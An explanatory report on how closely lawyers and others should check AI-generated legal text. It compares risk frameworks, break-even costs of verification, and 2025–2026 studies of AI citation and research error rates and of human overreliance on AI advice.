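*Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) sorts uses of AI into four levels according to how much harm an error could do, how easily a person would discover it and whether the output involves legal interpretation. The guidance comes from the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. The institute is part of a company that sells legal research tools.

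Minimal-risk uses are mostly administrative, such as summarising a meeting, drafting an email or retrieving data from routine court filings for internal use. The output should be easy to verify, and a person need only provide general supervision, which the consortium calls "human-on-the-loop". Moderate-risk output informs professional work and has to be accurate, but any errors should be possible to find and fix. Examples are doing research on a reliable platform, transcribing a recording and helping with routine filings. A "human-in-the-loop" must verify the content, including citations and how the text characterises them.

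High-risk output interprets or applies the law in ways that could directly affect someone's rights or the outcome of a case. Examples include drafting a substantive brief or judicial opinion and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A person must engage actively and make the final decision. At the last level, unacceptable risk, no amount of review is enough. For example, AI should not make final decisions about incarceration, housing or family relations, or assess whether a witness is credible. The consortium also bans AI-written first drafts that might improperly sway a decision-maker, even subconsciously. This is unusual because most rules are based on the assumption that a person who reviews a draft can undo its influence.

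The guidance has four risk levels but only two kinds of check. Moderate and high risk both require a human in the loop, and the guidance doesn't specify how many sources a reviewer should open at each level. The consortium wants review to become more rigorous as risk rises, but a clerk who moves a document from moderate to high risk isn't told what additional checks to do.

The guidance also rates types of tool. Productivity tools carry minimal to moderate risk, research tools moderate, drafting and public-facing tools moderate to high, and decision-support tools high. The key points in Runyon's summary for the Thomson Reuters Institute, *Generative AI in legal*, list productivity tools as "low" risk, which omits the upper half of their range. Runyon also stresses that the ratings depend on how a tool is used. A scheduling tool is normally minimal risk but becomes high risk in an urgent national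 security case. A translation tool can start as research support and later support a decision.

Judge Bowon Kwon of South Korea's IP High Court, whom Runyon quotes, warns against relying on categories alone. Kwon suggests asking whether you would delegate the task to another person and be comfortable doing so publicly. This is a sensible guide to whether to use AI at all, but it is less useful for deciding how much to check. A lawyer might delegate a search for precedents to a junior colleague whose typical mistakes she knows, yet not know what mistakes a new AI tool makes.

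Runyon's examples of the two kinds of oversight are more concrete than the guidance. A law clerk is "in the loop" when researching case law with AI and checking that the references are sound, and "on the loop" when monitoring the automatic extraction of case data and spot-checking the results. Like the factory samples, these spot checks are useful mainly for measuring the error rate.

Individual professionals use simpler versions. In the blog post *AI Output*, Hom (2026), an auditor, quickly checks internal work, such as a summary of a team discussion, and carefully validates anything that goes to a stakeholder or informs a key decision. She also opens the sources the tool cites and personally verifies any number that will go into a decision or a report. Her rules follow the order suggested earlier for the adviser, considering first where the document will go and then what it claims.

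### Rules from outside law

Aleksandr Tiulkanov drew a one-page flowchart for deciding whether it is safe to use ChatGPT. UNESCO reproduced it, and *AI basics*, a guide for students at the Australian Catholic University, writes it out step by step. The user first asks whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, the user asks whether they have the expertise to verify the output, and then whether they are able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for any inaccuracy they miss. If the answer to either question is no, ChatGPT is unsafe for the task. If both answers are yes, it is possible to use ChatGPT as long as the user verifies every word and sentence.

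The flowchart accounts for the checker's knowledge, which most of the legal rules cover only through a general duty of competence. But it requires the same word-by-word check for output whose truth matters slightly as for output that could ruin a client, so someone who followed it exactly would spend far more time checking than recommended under the search model.

In a blog post, Peter Purgathofer objects that the first question treats every output as either true or false, when much writing is neither. His example is a song that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which was probably just bad. He also points out that "safe" could refer to privacy, and that a prompt can give away confidential information even when the output is harmless. In the adviser's memo, the first objection applies mainly to the opening, because asking whether a greeting is true won't show that it is too familiar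 for a client who is about to lose a supplier.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a credibility framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. It combines a model's influence, meaning how far a decision depends on its output rather than on other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. The idea of influence also applies well to a memo. If the AI draft is the adviser's only source for her client's revenue, the choice of legal rule depends entirely on the draft. If she works from the accounts and the draft repeats the figure, a mistake in the draft is far less likely to lead her to the wrong rule, although the consequence of choosing the wrong rule is the same.

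Translators had two levels of checking before most chatbot users did. The international standard ISO 18587 separates light from full post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. Light post-editing aims for a text that readers can understand, and full post-editing for one comparable to a human translation. The level depends on the quality the client wants. Light post-editing differs from light review because the post-editor can compare the translation with the original text. Even a light edit can therefore catch a mistranslated figure, while the adviser reading her memo from top to bottom has no original to compare it with.

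The EU's AI Act also has risk tiers, but they rank uses of AI systems rather than passages of text, so the adviser can't use them to decide which sentence to check.

| Framework | What it ranks | What decides the rank | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | A tool doing a particular task | The tool, the task and the lawyer's experience | No fixed levels; less checking where experience justifies it |
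| New York model rule, Part 161 | Nothing; all AI-assisted court papers count alike | No ranking | Careful review, and independent assurance that nothing is fabricated |
| New York interim policy | Tasks and tools of court staff | Whether the task is legal work; who will rely on a summary | Thorough review; some summaries checked against the original; no general-purpose AI for legal research or writing |
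| AI Policy Consortium | Uses and types of tool | Possible harm, legal interpretation, ease of finding errors | General supervision, then active review; some uses ruled out |
| Tiulkanov's flowchart | An intended use of ChatGPT | Whether truth matters; the user's expertise and responsibility | None, every word, or no use of ChatGPT |
| FDA credibility framework | A model in a particular use | The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | More evidence that the model is credible as risk rises |
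| ISO 18587 | The post-editing of a translation | The quality wanted | Light or full post-editing |

Most of these rules address stakes in some form. They refer to error rates mainly through words such as "experience" and "credible". The consortium goes further and wants legal AI tools' hallucination rates evaluated against specific thresholds, but it doesn't say what those thresholds should be. None of the texts gives an error rate at which a lawyer or student should start or stop checking. The rules also hardly mention how long a check takes, except where the consortium describes minimal-risk output as easy to verify. Someone who follows them can therefore learn which passages deserve more attention, but not whether the extra attention is worth the time.

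### The memo under two frameworks

The consortium's ratings and Tiulkanov's flowchart give different instructions for the memo to the manufacturer that wants to end its supply contract. Neither was written for such a memo, and another reader might classify some parts of the memo differently.

| Part of the memo | AI Policy Consortium | Tiulkanov's flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | Minimal risk: general supervision | Truth doesn't matter: no check |
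| Court citation | Moderate risk: verify the citation and what the memo claims about the case | Verify every word |
| Notice period | High risk: active review and the adviser's own legal judgement | Verify every word if she has the expertise; otherwise don't use ChatGPT |
| Revenue figure | Minimal risk as retrieved data, or moderate as a fact that informs her advice | Verify every word |

The consortium's guidance and the flowchart agree most on the citation, which both require the adviser to look up and read. They differ most on the notice period if she is new to this area of law. The consortium's guidance lets her use the draft if she engages with it and makes the final decision herself, but the flowchart requires her to stop because she lacks the expertise to verify the answer. The flowchart guards against a real risk, since a reviewer who doesn't know the rule may approve a wrong one,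 but its result depends on what "expertise" means. A newcomer who can find the current statute and confirm that it applies can verify the 60 days, even if she didn't know the figure beforehand. Reading the word strictly would deny the tool to the people who most need its help, though a loose reading would also let people use it who wrongly think they understand a statute.

The revenue figure shows a different weakness. The consortium's nearest example is retrieving data from routine court filings, which it rates as minimal risk. That makes sense if the tool has the filing. But if the tool doesn't have the client's accounts, the figure in the memo may be a guess, and it would look the same on the page as a retrieved one. The Bocconi article and Gogovi's rule for students come closer to capturing this difference. The article separates transforming existing text from retrieving facts, and Gogovi's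 rule depends on whether a tool can access the papers it describes. The flowchart avoids the problem because the figure's truth matters whether it was retrieved or guessed.

The two frameworks agree much more when the adviser rates the memo as a single document. Under the consortium's framework, the memo is high risk or close to it because it applies the law to a client's position. Under the flowchart, she has to check every word because the memo's truth plainly matters. Both results waste effort on the greeting. The frameworks diverge when she divides the memo into parts to save time, and saving time is the reason for ranking claims.

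Neither ranking would lead her to the contract's 120-day notice clause, because the memo doesn't mention it and there is no output to rate.

### Proportionate checking without error rates

Williams accepts that checking should be proportionate, but he criticizes the rules for requiring this without the evidence that would make it possible. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer should check in proportion to the tool and the task. But the studies of legal AI so far are too few and too narrow to show how a particular tool will perform at a particular task, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Without such evidence, a lawyer has no basis for checking less, so she must either verify everything or accept a risk of unknown size.

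Williams analysed ten documents that bind or guide people in New York's justice system and found that they call for the missing figures. Training material for lawyers suggests asking whether a tool's error rate is known and acceptable. Guidance for legal aid organisations recommends defining success metrics that include error rates. These organisations have small budgets, and each would have to repeat the work separately, so nobody could compare the results.

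He argues that institutions offer procedure instead of evidence: written policies, training courses, private pilots, specialist advisers and a human reviewer at the end. Each leaves a record that somebody took care, but none establishes how much care is enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case he cites, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy already required independent verification. Specialist advisers, like everyone else, have no settled findings to draw on. Pilots do produce some evidence, but it is usually limited, unshared and soon out of date.

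Williams thinks the evidence exists in one area of legal work, technology-assisted review, in which software helps lawyers in large lawsuits find the relevant documents among those they hold. Lawyers can label a sample by hand and calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found and what share of its selections were relevant. Courts have accepted this method for over a decade. It works because the set of documents is fixed, a person can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Williams argues that generated text lacks all three features. Each document is unique, checking some outputs takes as long as writing them, and one invented citation in a brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents.

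Williams's argument goes a little too far for some parts of a memo. Whether a cited case exists is a yes-or-no question that a database search can settle in moments, and a firm could easily count the invented cases in a few hundred of its own drafts. Williams calls citation checking a defined task with adequate tool support. His argument is much stronger for the quality of legal reasoning, where two competent lawyers may disagree about the right answer, and for omissions, which nobody can count without redoing the work.

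### Rules that need no error data

The New York court system's advisory committee on AI made an argument that also answers Williams. In a memorandum quoted in Mondaq's *The more things change the more they stay the same*, the committee argued that the proposed rule created no new duty, because existing rules already effectively required lawyers and parties to review a paper before submitting it. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, an article by a New York judge, likewise describes both Part 161 and the interim policy as largely reflecting obligations that judges and lawyers already had. Lawyers were already responsible for misquotations in their briefs, whether or not they knew how often their junior colleagues misquoted decisions.

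A uniform duty has practical advantages. It doesn't go out of date when a company changes its model, and a lawyer can't escape it by claiming that her tool is reliable. It can also correct the incentive problem described earlier, in which an employee checks too little because she bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a bad citation. Having to sign, with a possible sanction for errors, shifts more of the loss to her. This works even if the court doesn't know the error rate, because the signer has a reason to find it out or to check regardless.

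Uniform rules work well at both extremes of risk, where choosing a sensible check doesn't require an accurate error rate. Suppose that confirming a case exists takes two minutes, and that an invented case loses 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking saves time on average if more than one citation in 300 is invented. A lawyer who doubts that her tool's error rate is below that can look up every case without knowing whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. She will read the opening paragraph anyway, so a light review of it takes almost no extra time.

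The rules work less well between these extremes. Suppose that reading the decision closely enough to see whether it supports the memo takes 45 minutes, and that missing a real but irrelevant case also loses 600 minutes. The check then saves time on average only if more than 7.5% of the citations that survive the database search have this fault. A lawyer can't tell by intuition whether the rate is that high, and a duty to review carefully doesn't settle the question. She may still have a professional duty to read the decision, but whether the same effort makes sense for an internal note that no court will see depends on the error rate, which she doesn't know.

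Part 161's model rule includes a duty to ensure that a paper contains no fictitious cases, which needs no error data. But under the same paragraph of the rule, anyone who uses an AI tool is also expected to understand its "capabilities and limitations", which requires evidence about what the tool gets wrong. This expectation extends to people who represent themselves in court. They may have no access to a commercial legal database and little idea whether a real decision supports their case, and Williams is surely right that they are badly placed to discover a tool's error rate.

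## How often AI is wrong, by kind of content

The adviser would look up cases if more than one citation in 300 were invented, and read the decisions if more than 7.5% of real cases failed to support the point they were cited for. Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about the first rate but much less about the second.

### Invented sources

Liu and colleagues sent the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT model, ending with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases and counted a citation as wrong if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The error rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Even the lowest rate is nearly four times the adviser's threshold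 of one in 300.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, including less famous ones. If each brief has ten citations and errors are independent, about 12% of briefs will contain at least one bad citation at an error rate of 1.23% per citation, and about 49% will at 6.57%.

AI gets references to academic papers wrong more often. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% (DeepSeek) and 95% (Hunyuan) of their references were invalid. The rate also depends on the topic. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier test of four models in which it passed 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. No single figure can replace the older 30–50% on which Gogovi's rule for students is based, but even the lowest rate in *GhostCite* is far too high to justify not looking references up.

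The best models, however, rarely invent statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions from Thai court decisions to 33 models and counted a citation as invented if the law or the section didn't exist. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

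Those 6,157 citations aren't independent, because they all come from the same 500 questions. If they were, the true rate for Claude Fable 5.1 would very probably be below one in 2,000, too low to justify looking up each section just to confirm that it exists. The margin is wide enough that this conclusion probably holds anyway.

The adviser shouldn't assume that result applies to court cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of the models' mentions of precedents and 14.8% of their mentions of statutes. It counted misquotations of real laws as errors, so its rates aren't comparable with the Thai ones, but the gap between precedents and statutes is large. A likely reason is that textbooks and judgments often repeat the same sections of a code, while most court decisions are rarely mentioned.

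Reported error rates also depend on what each study counts as an error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that studies check from three to more than seven parts of a reference. Titles are the most accurate part and DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) the least, so a test that checks DOIs will tend to report a higher error rate for the same model. Definitions also differ on whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference is a hallucination. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that counting such cases differently changed which citation checker ranked first.

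### What web search does to citations

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems gave in answer to research questions. It counted a link as invented if the page didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links, though some of those links may have been real, because the archive misses some pages.

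Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the share of invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links in ordinary search mode and 13.3% in "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research system invented 3.5%. *GhostCite* also found that online search had no consistent effect on invalid references.

A model with a search tool can still write a reference from memory. Some of the systems gave dead links to pages that had once existed, which suggests they were using a real but outdated index. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was invented. Rao and colleagues think those addresses may not have come from search results, though they couldn't see inside the systems to confirm it.

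They didn't test whether the working links supported what the systems wrote.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A real source may still fail to support a legal claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should check whether the cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction and on the right date. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that in 933 of 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI hallucinations, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. The database lists only errors that somebody caught, so it can't give an error rate.

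A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives the example of asking a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but the lawyer says the case doesn't match the tool's description when you read it.

Demir ran the test that comes closest to the adviser's second threshold. It uses 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the description of what that case decided has been removed, and a model has to choose it from five options. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as a sixth option. Six text-generating models, tested in October 2026, picked a wrong description in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those passages.

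Even when the right description was on the list, Gemini's scores imply that it chose a wrong one about 10% of the time. That is above 7.5%, so it favours reading the decision, but only weakly. The wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one, the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the test was multiple choice, unlike writing a memo.

A different measure shows the same gap in the Thai results. Akarajaradwong and colleagues scored how well each model's citations matched the sections the court had relied on, where 1 means the model cited all of them and nothing else. When answering from memory, no model scored above 0.60, including those that invented almost nothing. Some of the extra sections were harmless, since they often came from the same act, but many of the sections the court had relied on were missing.

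So for the strongest models, the errors that remain are increasingly the kind that only reading the source exposes.

### Answers to legal research questions

The best-known error rates for AI legal research, including the 17–33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools, are now out of date. An earlier test asked general models about federal court cases, and GPT-4 got 58% wrong. Williams gives the highest error rate in that test as 82%, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives it as 88%, for Llama 2. The newer tests below use different questions and count errors differently, so they don't show how much those rates have changed.

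*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across the fifty American states. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested systems that retrieve passages of law and then write an answer from them. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models search tools and open-ended questions written by practising lawyers.

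| Test | Tools | Questions | What counts as an error | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afane and colleagues | Westlaw AI; Lexis+ AI | 1,647 yes-or-no questions on state unemployment insurance law | The wrong answer, judged by a government compilation | 42%; 36% |
| Das and colleagues | Eight retrieval systems using GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama or Mixtral | 317 questions on EU data protection law and a national civil code | At least one claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support | 8–48% |
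| Drozdov and colleagues | 13 models released February–June 2026, with search | 413 questions on US law | Any required point missing, or any cited source that fails a check | 57–87% |

The newest models appear to do worst in the last column, mostly because of how the answers are marked. Each answer in Drozdov and colleagues' test has to meet about nine requirements, and missing one fails it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of answers completely right but earned 85% of the available credit. If its misses were spread at random, only about 23% of its answers would be perfect. Its errors evidently cluster in the harder questions, so an adviser who has just read several good answers can't assume the next one will be good.

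Most failures were due to missing content. On average across the models, 29.5% of answers missed a point that the question writers had marked as most important. Only 4.3% of answers met every requirement but failed because of a bad source. The marking is somewhat noisy. An AI model did it, and it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 86.7% of sample answers, about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

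The two commercial tools in Afane and colleagues' test made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of the state laws on the government's list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the listed laws. A lawyer could remove Westlaw AI's false answers by checking them against the statutes, but checking the laws Lexis+ AI found would not recover the ones it missed.

These two error rates may be too high. Government lawyers had compiled the answer key by hand, and it had gaps. Correcting for them raised the measured accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of the same authors helped build, from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools. They also had to cut the background they gave Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters per question. Still, accuracies of 58% and 64% are not much better than the 50% expected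 from guessing.

### What an average hides

Das and colleagues report two error rates for each system, one per claim and one per answer. When GPT-5 used one search method to answer questions on data protection law, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. Its answers contained 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one bad claim. An adviser needs the first rate to decide whether to check a particular sentence, and the second to decide whether to send the whole answer unchecked.

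The search method mattered as much as the model. When Das and colleagues used a search that matches keywords, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained an error, compared with 36% when they used one that matches meaning. On the civil code, the shares were 8% and 22%. Buyers therefore can't infer much about a product's error rate from a vendor's statement that it "runs on GPT-5".

Accuracy also varies by subject. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, the models gave fully correct answers an average of 44% of the time in health law and 15% in family law. Rao and colleagues found that 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare. An adviser who tests a tool on one subject and uses it for another could misjudge its reliability by a factor of three or four.

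### Memory, search and a supplied source

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had each model answer the same Thai questions first from memory, then with a search tool, and finally with a prompt that included the sections the court had relied on. Scores are out of ten, using the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the law supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
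| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

A model has to recall the law when it answers from memory, find it when it has a search tool, and only read and apply it when someone supplies the text. DeepSeek's model could recall little Thai law but searched well, so the search tool raised its score by 2.6 points. Qwen3-8B never used the tool and scored slightly lower with it than without, so a "search" button doesn't guarantee that the model searched.

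Supplying the source removes the first two problems but not the third. With the right sections in the prompt, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72–92% of their answers, so even the best model got the outcome wrong roughly one time in twelve. On the Japanese bar exam, adding the relevant law to the prompt lowered every model's rate of false citations but did not eliminate them.

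Accuracy drops much more without tools on questions about American law. Claude Opus 4.8's share of fully correct answers fell from 42.9% to 8.7% when it had to answer from memory. Part of that drop is probably due to the marking, because a correct answer had to cite particular authorities, which a model without search can't look up. Models recall individual cases better than the 8.7% suggests. When Demir gave the strongest models only a case's citation and five options for what the case had decided, they chose correctly about three times in four. These results cover only legal knowledge, so they don't show how often a model gets a date or a population figure wrong.

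Summaries and rewrites should be the safest of these tasks, because the user supplies everything the tool needs. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats unsupported statements and omissions as the failures to look for, but doesn't measure how often they occur. As a rough guide, Das and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote answers from retrieved law, 1–6% of their claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence. That range doesn't include omissions. The rate of unsupported or contradicted claims may well be lower for a plain summary, because some of the errors must have come from retrieving the wrong passage, which can't happen when the user pastes in the document.

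### Why company-specific claims fail

All of these tests used public law or published papers. A client's accounts and contracts are private, so outside researchers can't easily test a tool on them. A firm that wants to know the error rate for these documents will usually have to measure it itself. The public results still help explain why AI gets claims about them wrong.

The simplest reason AI gets a fact wrong is that it did not have the fact. For example, if nobody gave it the client's accounts, it has to guess the revenue. In Demir's experiment, most models that were given something close to the right answer used it. This suggests that an adviser who pastes in the 2024 accounts and asks for 2025 revenue may well get the 2024 figure labelled as 2025.

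Facts about a company also change as prices rise and contracts get amended, and an old version can sit in a shared folder beside the new one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of using the wrong version in Thai law. Half of the 156,650 court decisions they examined cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 models either the text in force at the time of the case or today's version. Where the rule had changed, using the wrong version lowered the score by 0.45 points out of ten. The models' citations still matched the court's almost as well, because the section number was usually still right. Similarly, a memo could cite clause 14 of the supply contract correctly but give the notice period from a superseded draft.

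Customer-policy questions are also difficult because customers are often mistaken about the policy. Someone may ask when a refund will arrive under a 60-day guarantee that actually lasts 30 days. Das and colleagues found high error rates on manually written questions that contained a false assumption. Questions phrased as an ordinary citizen would ask them, which support chatbots also get often, tended to produce more errors than questions phrased by legal experts.

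Figures from public filings fall in between. The filing may have been in the training material, but each number in it probably appeared only a few times, and next year's filing replaces it. Models do better when the right filing is pasted in, because they can read the figure instead of recalling it.

Supplying the accounts is worthwhile for the adviser, but she may still need to check the revenue figure. If a check takes a minute and a wrong figure loses her an hour, checking saves time when more than one figure in 60, or about 1.7%, is wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got 1–6% wrong when working from retrieved law, a range that includes rates above and below that threshold. If the AI gave the figure from memory, she should look it up.

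### Which rates have fallen

Newer models have improved most clearly on invented sources. The rate for court cases rose with GPT-5.1 but is still well below GPT-3.5's 25%, and the best models almost never invent a Thai statute. For academic references, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* quotes an early count in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% and GPT-4 18%. The best model in *GhostCite* fabricated 14%, only slightly less than GPT-4, though the test was different. None of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of models for real sources that don't support the claim or for complete answers to research questions.

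The tasks mostly ranked as expected. All the commercial models in the Thai test scored lowest from memory and higher with search, and nearly all scored higher still when given the relevant law. But scores differed more between models than between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.38 even when given the right law. A rule such as checking answers from memory and trusting answers based on supplied text can therefore work for a single tool but mislead someone who uses more than one.

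None of these studies measured errors in greetings, routine emails or other ordinary drafting, so the assumption that such errors are rare is still based on experience.

### Severity and visibility

A few of the 2026 tests have begun to account for the severity of errors, which Williams found missing from studies of legal AI. Drozdov and colleagues weight each required point from one to three, with the central legal conclusion at three. These weights reflect each point's importance to the answer, but they don't measure how much missing it would harm a client.

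Das and colleagues try to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that merely lack support, but their figures for this are inconsistent and can't be accepted as reported. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, they report that 8.3% of answers contain a claim of either kind and 16.6% contain a contradicted one. Under their definitions, the second number can't be larger than the first.

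Demir treats a wrong citation as one, five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, and finds that the best way to use the models depends on the ratio. At a ratio of ten, most of the best arrangements send more than half of the items to a person. He knows of no study that has estimated the real ratio for legal research.

Researchers have given less attention to how easy errors are to spot. Kim and colleagues sort 14 kinds of citation error by the effort a person needs to find them. A publication date in the future is obvious, an invented DOI takes one lookup to detect, and a title that differs from a real one by a word or two takes careful comparison. They set these levels by judgement and didn't time anyone. They also built most of the false references themselves, in roughly equal numbers of each kind, so we can't tell from their collection which kinds are common.

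When the adviser compares tools, the one with the lower error rate may leave more errors in her memos after she checks the citations. Suppose one tool gets six citations in a hundred wrong, all of them invented cases, and another gets three wrong, all of them real cases that don't support the point. If she looks up every case but doesn't read the decisions, she will catch all six of the first tool's errors and none of the second's.

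## Experiments on whether people check more when more is at stake

Advice to check high-stakes claims more closely helps only if people follow it and the extra checking finds the errors. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) say that the likely consequences of an error guide how much they verify. Several experiments have tested whether people behave this way, mostly by offering more money for right answers. Higher stakes usually changed what people did but didn't always help them catch mistakes.

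### A made-up bone disease

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people paid to do small online tasks to diagnose an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures built from eight blocks. A creature had the disease if its "X-ray" showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI system's recommendation for each. Twelve of the recommendations were wrong.

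Sixty people took part, and Johnson analysed the results of 52. For 24 of them, the disease was mild and a bonus of £1.50 shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. They also saw a warning on the screen, and their £4.50 bonus shrank if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to take longer, trust the AI less and catch more of its mistakes. They did take longer, but they trusted the AI about as much as the low-stakes group did, were no more accurate overall and accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong diagnoses (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). When a participant's own first diagnosis had been right and the AI's was wrong, the median person in the raised-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the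 low-stakes group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The extra time didn't help either. People who took longer over one of these cases were more likely to keep their right answer in the low-stakes group, but not in the raised-stakes group. Johnson writes in the abstract that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer, which is stronger than the figures support. The odds ratios are 3.09 for time and 0.32 for its interaction with raised stakes. They multiply to about 1, so extra time apparently neither helped nor hurt the raised-stakes group.

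Deferring to the AI was a poor way to earn the bonus, because it was right about only 70% of the X-rays and participants had seen it fail just as often during practice. Johnson suggests that the images left people unsure of their own judgement and that the pressure led them to let the AI decide.

This is one small experiment with pictures, and crowd workers may not behave like doctors or lawyers. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of five out of five, so the bonus and the invented danger may not have changed how high the stakes felt. The raised-stakes group also had a harder accuracy target, which may have affected them as much as the danger did. With 52 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from higher stakes, and the increase in overreliance could be partly chance. Still, the raised-stakes group took longer, so a firm that judged checking by time would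 have thought they were being more careful.

### Paying people to be right

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five experiments, in one of which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from a simulated AI when correct answers paid more. The 114 participants looked for the exit of difficult mazes, earning one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The researchers treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer.

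Making the check easier reduced overreliance more than raising the pay did. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, which lowered overreliance by 2.47 on the scale of the paper's statistical models. The fifty-fold pay rise lowered it by 0.93, though the two figures come from separate models. In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. People responded to both the ease of a check and the reward for being right, as the break-even calculation predicts.

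Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments that more closely resembled asking a chatbot for a fact. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know".

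The table shows how these payments changed behaviour. Each cell gives the figure without money at stake, then the figure with it.

| Experiment | Requests for AI advice, out of six | Right answers with AI | "I don't know" with AI | "I don't know" without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 17% → 21% |
| Reminder at every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 32% → 41% |
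| AI advice shown automatically | Not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 35% → 39% |

Having money at stake made people less willing to ask for the AI's advice and more likely to answer correctly, but they still did badly. In the last experiment, participants with AI advice and money at stake got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7% and got 79% wrong. They gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so they lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions. Participants without AI lost about four cents, and anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

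The improvement may not have come from checking. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. Without AI, money made almost no difference to the share of right answers in two of the three experiments, which suggests that it didn't lead many people to look up answers successfully. A simpler explanation is that people followed the AI less. The AI was nearly always wrong, so following it less was bound to help, even for someone who couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

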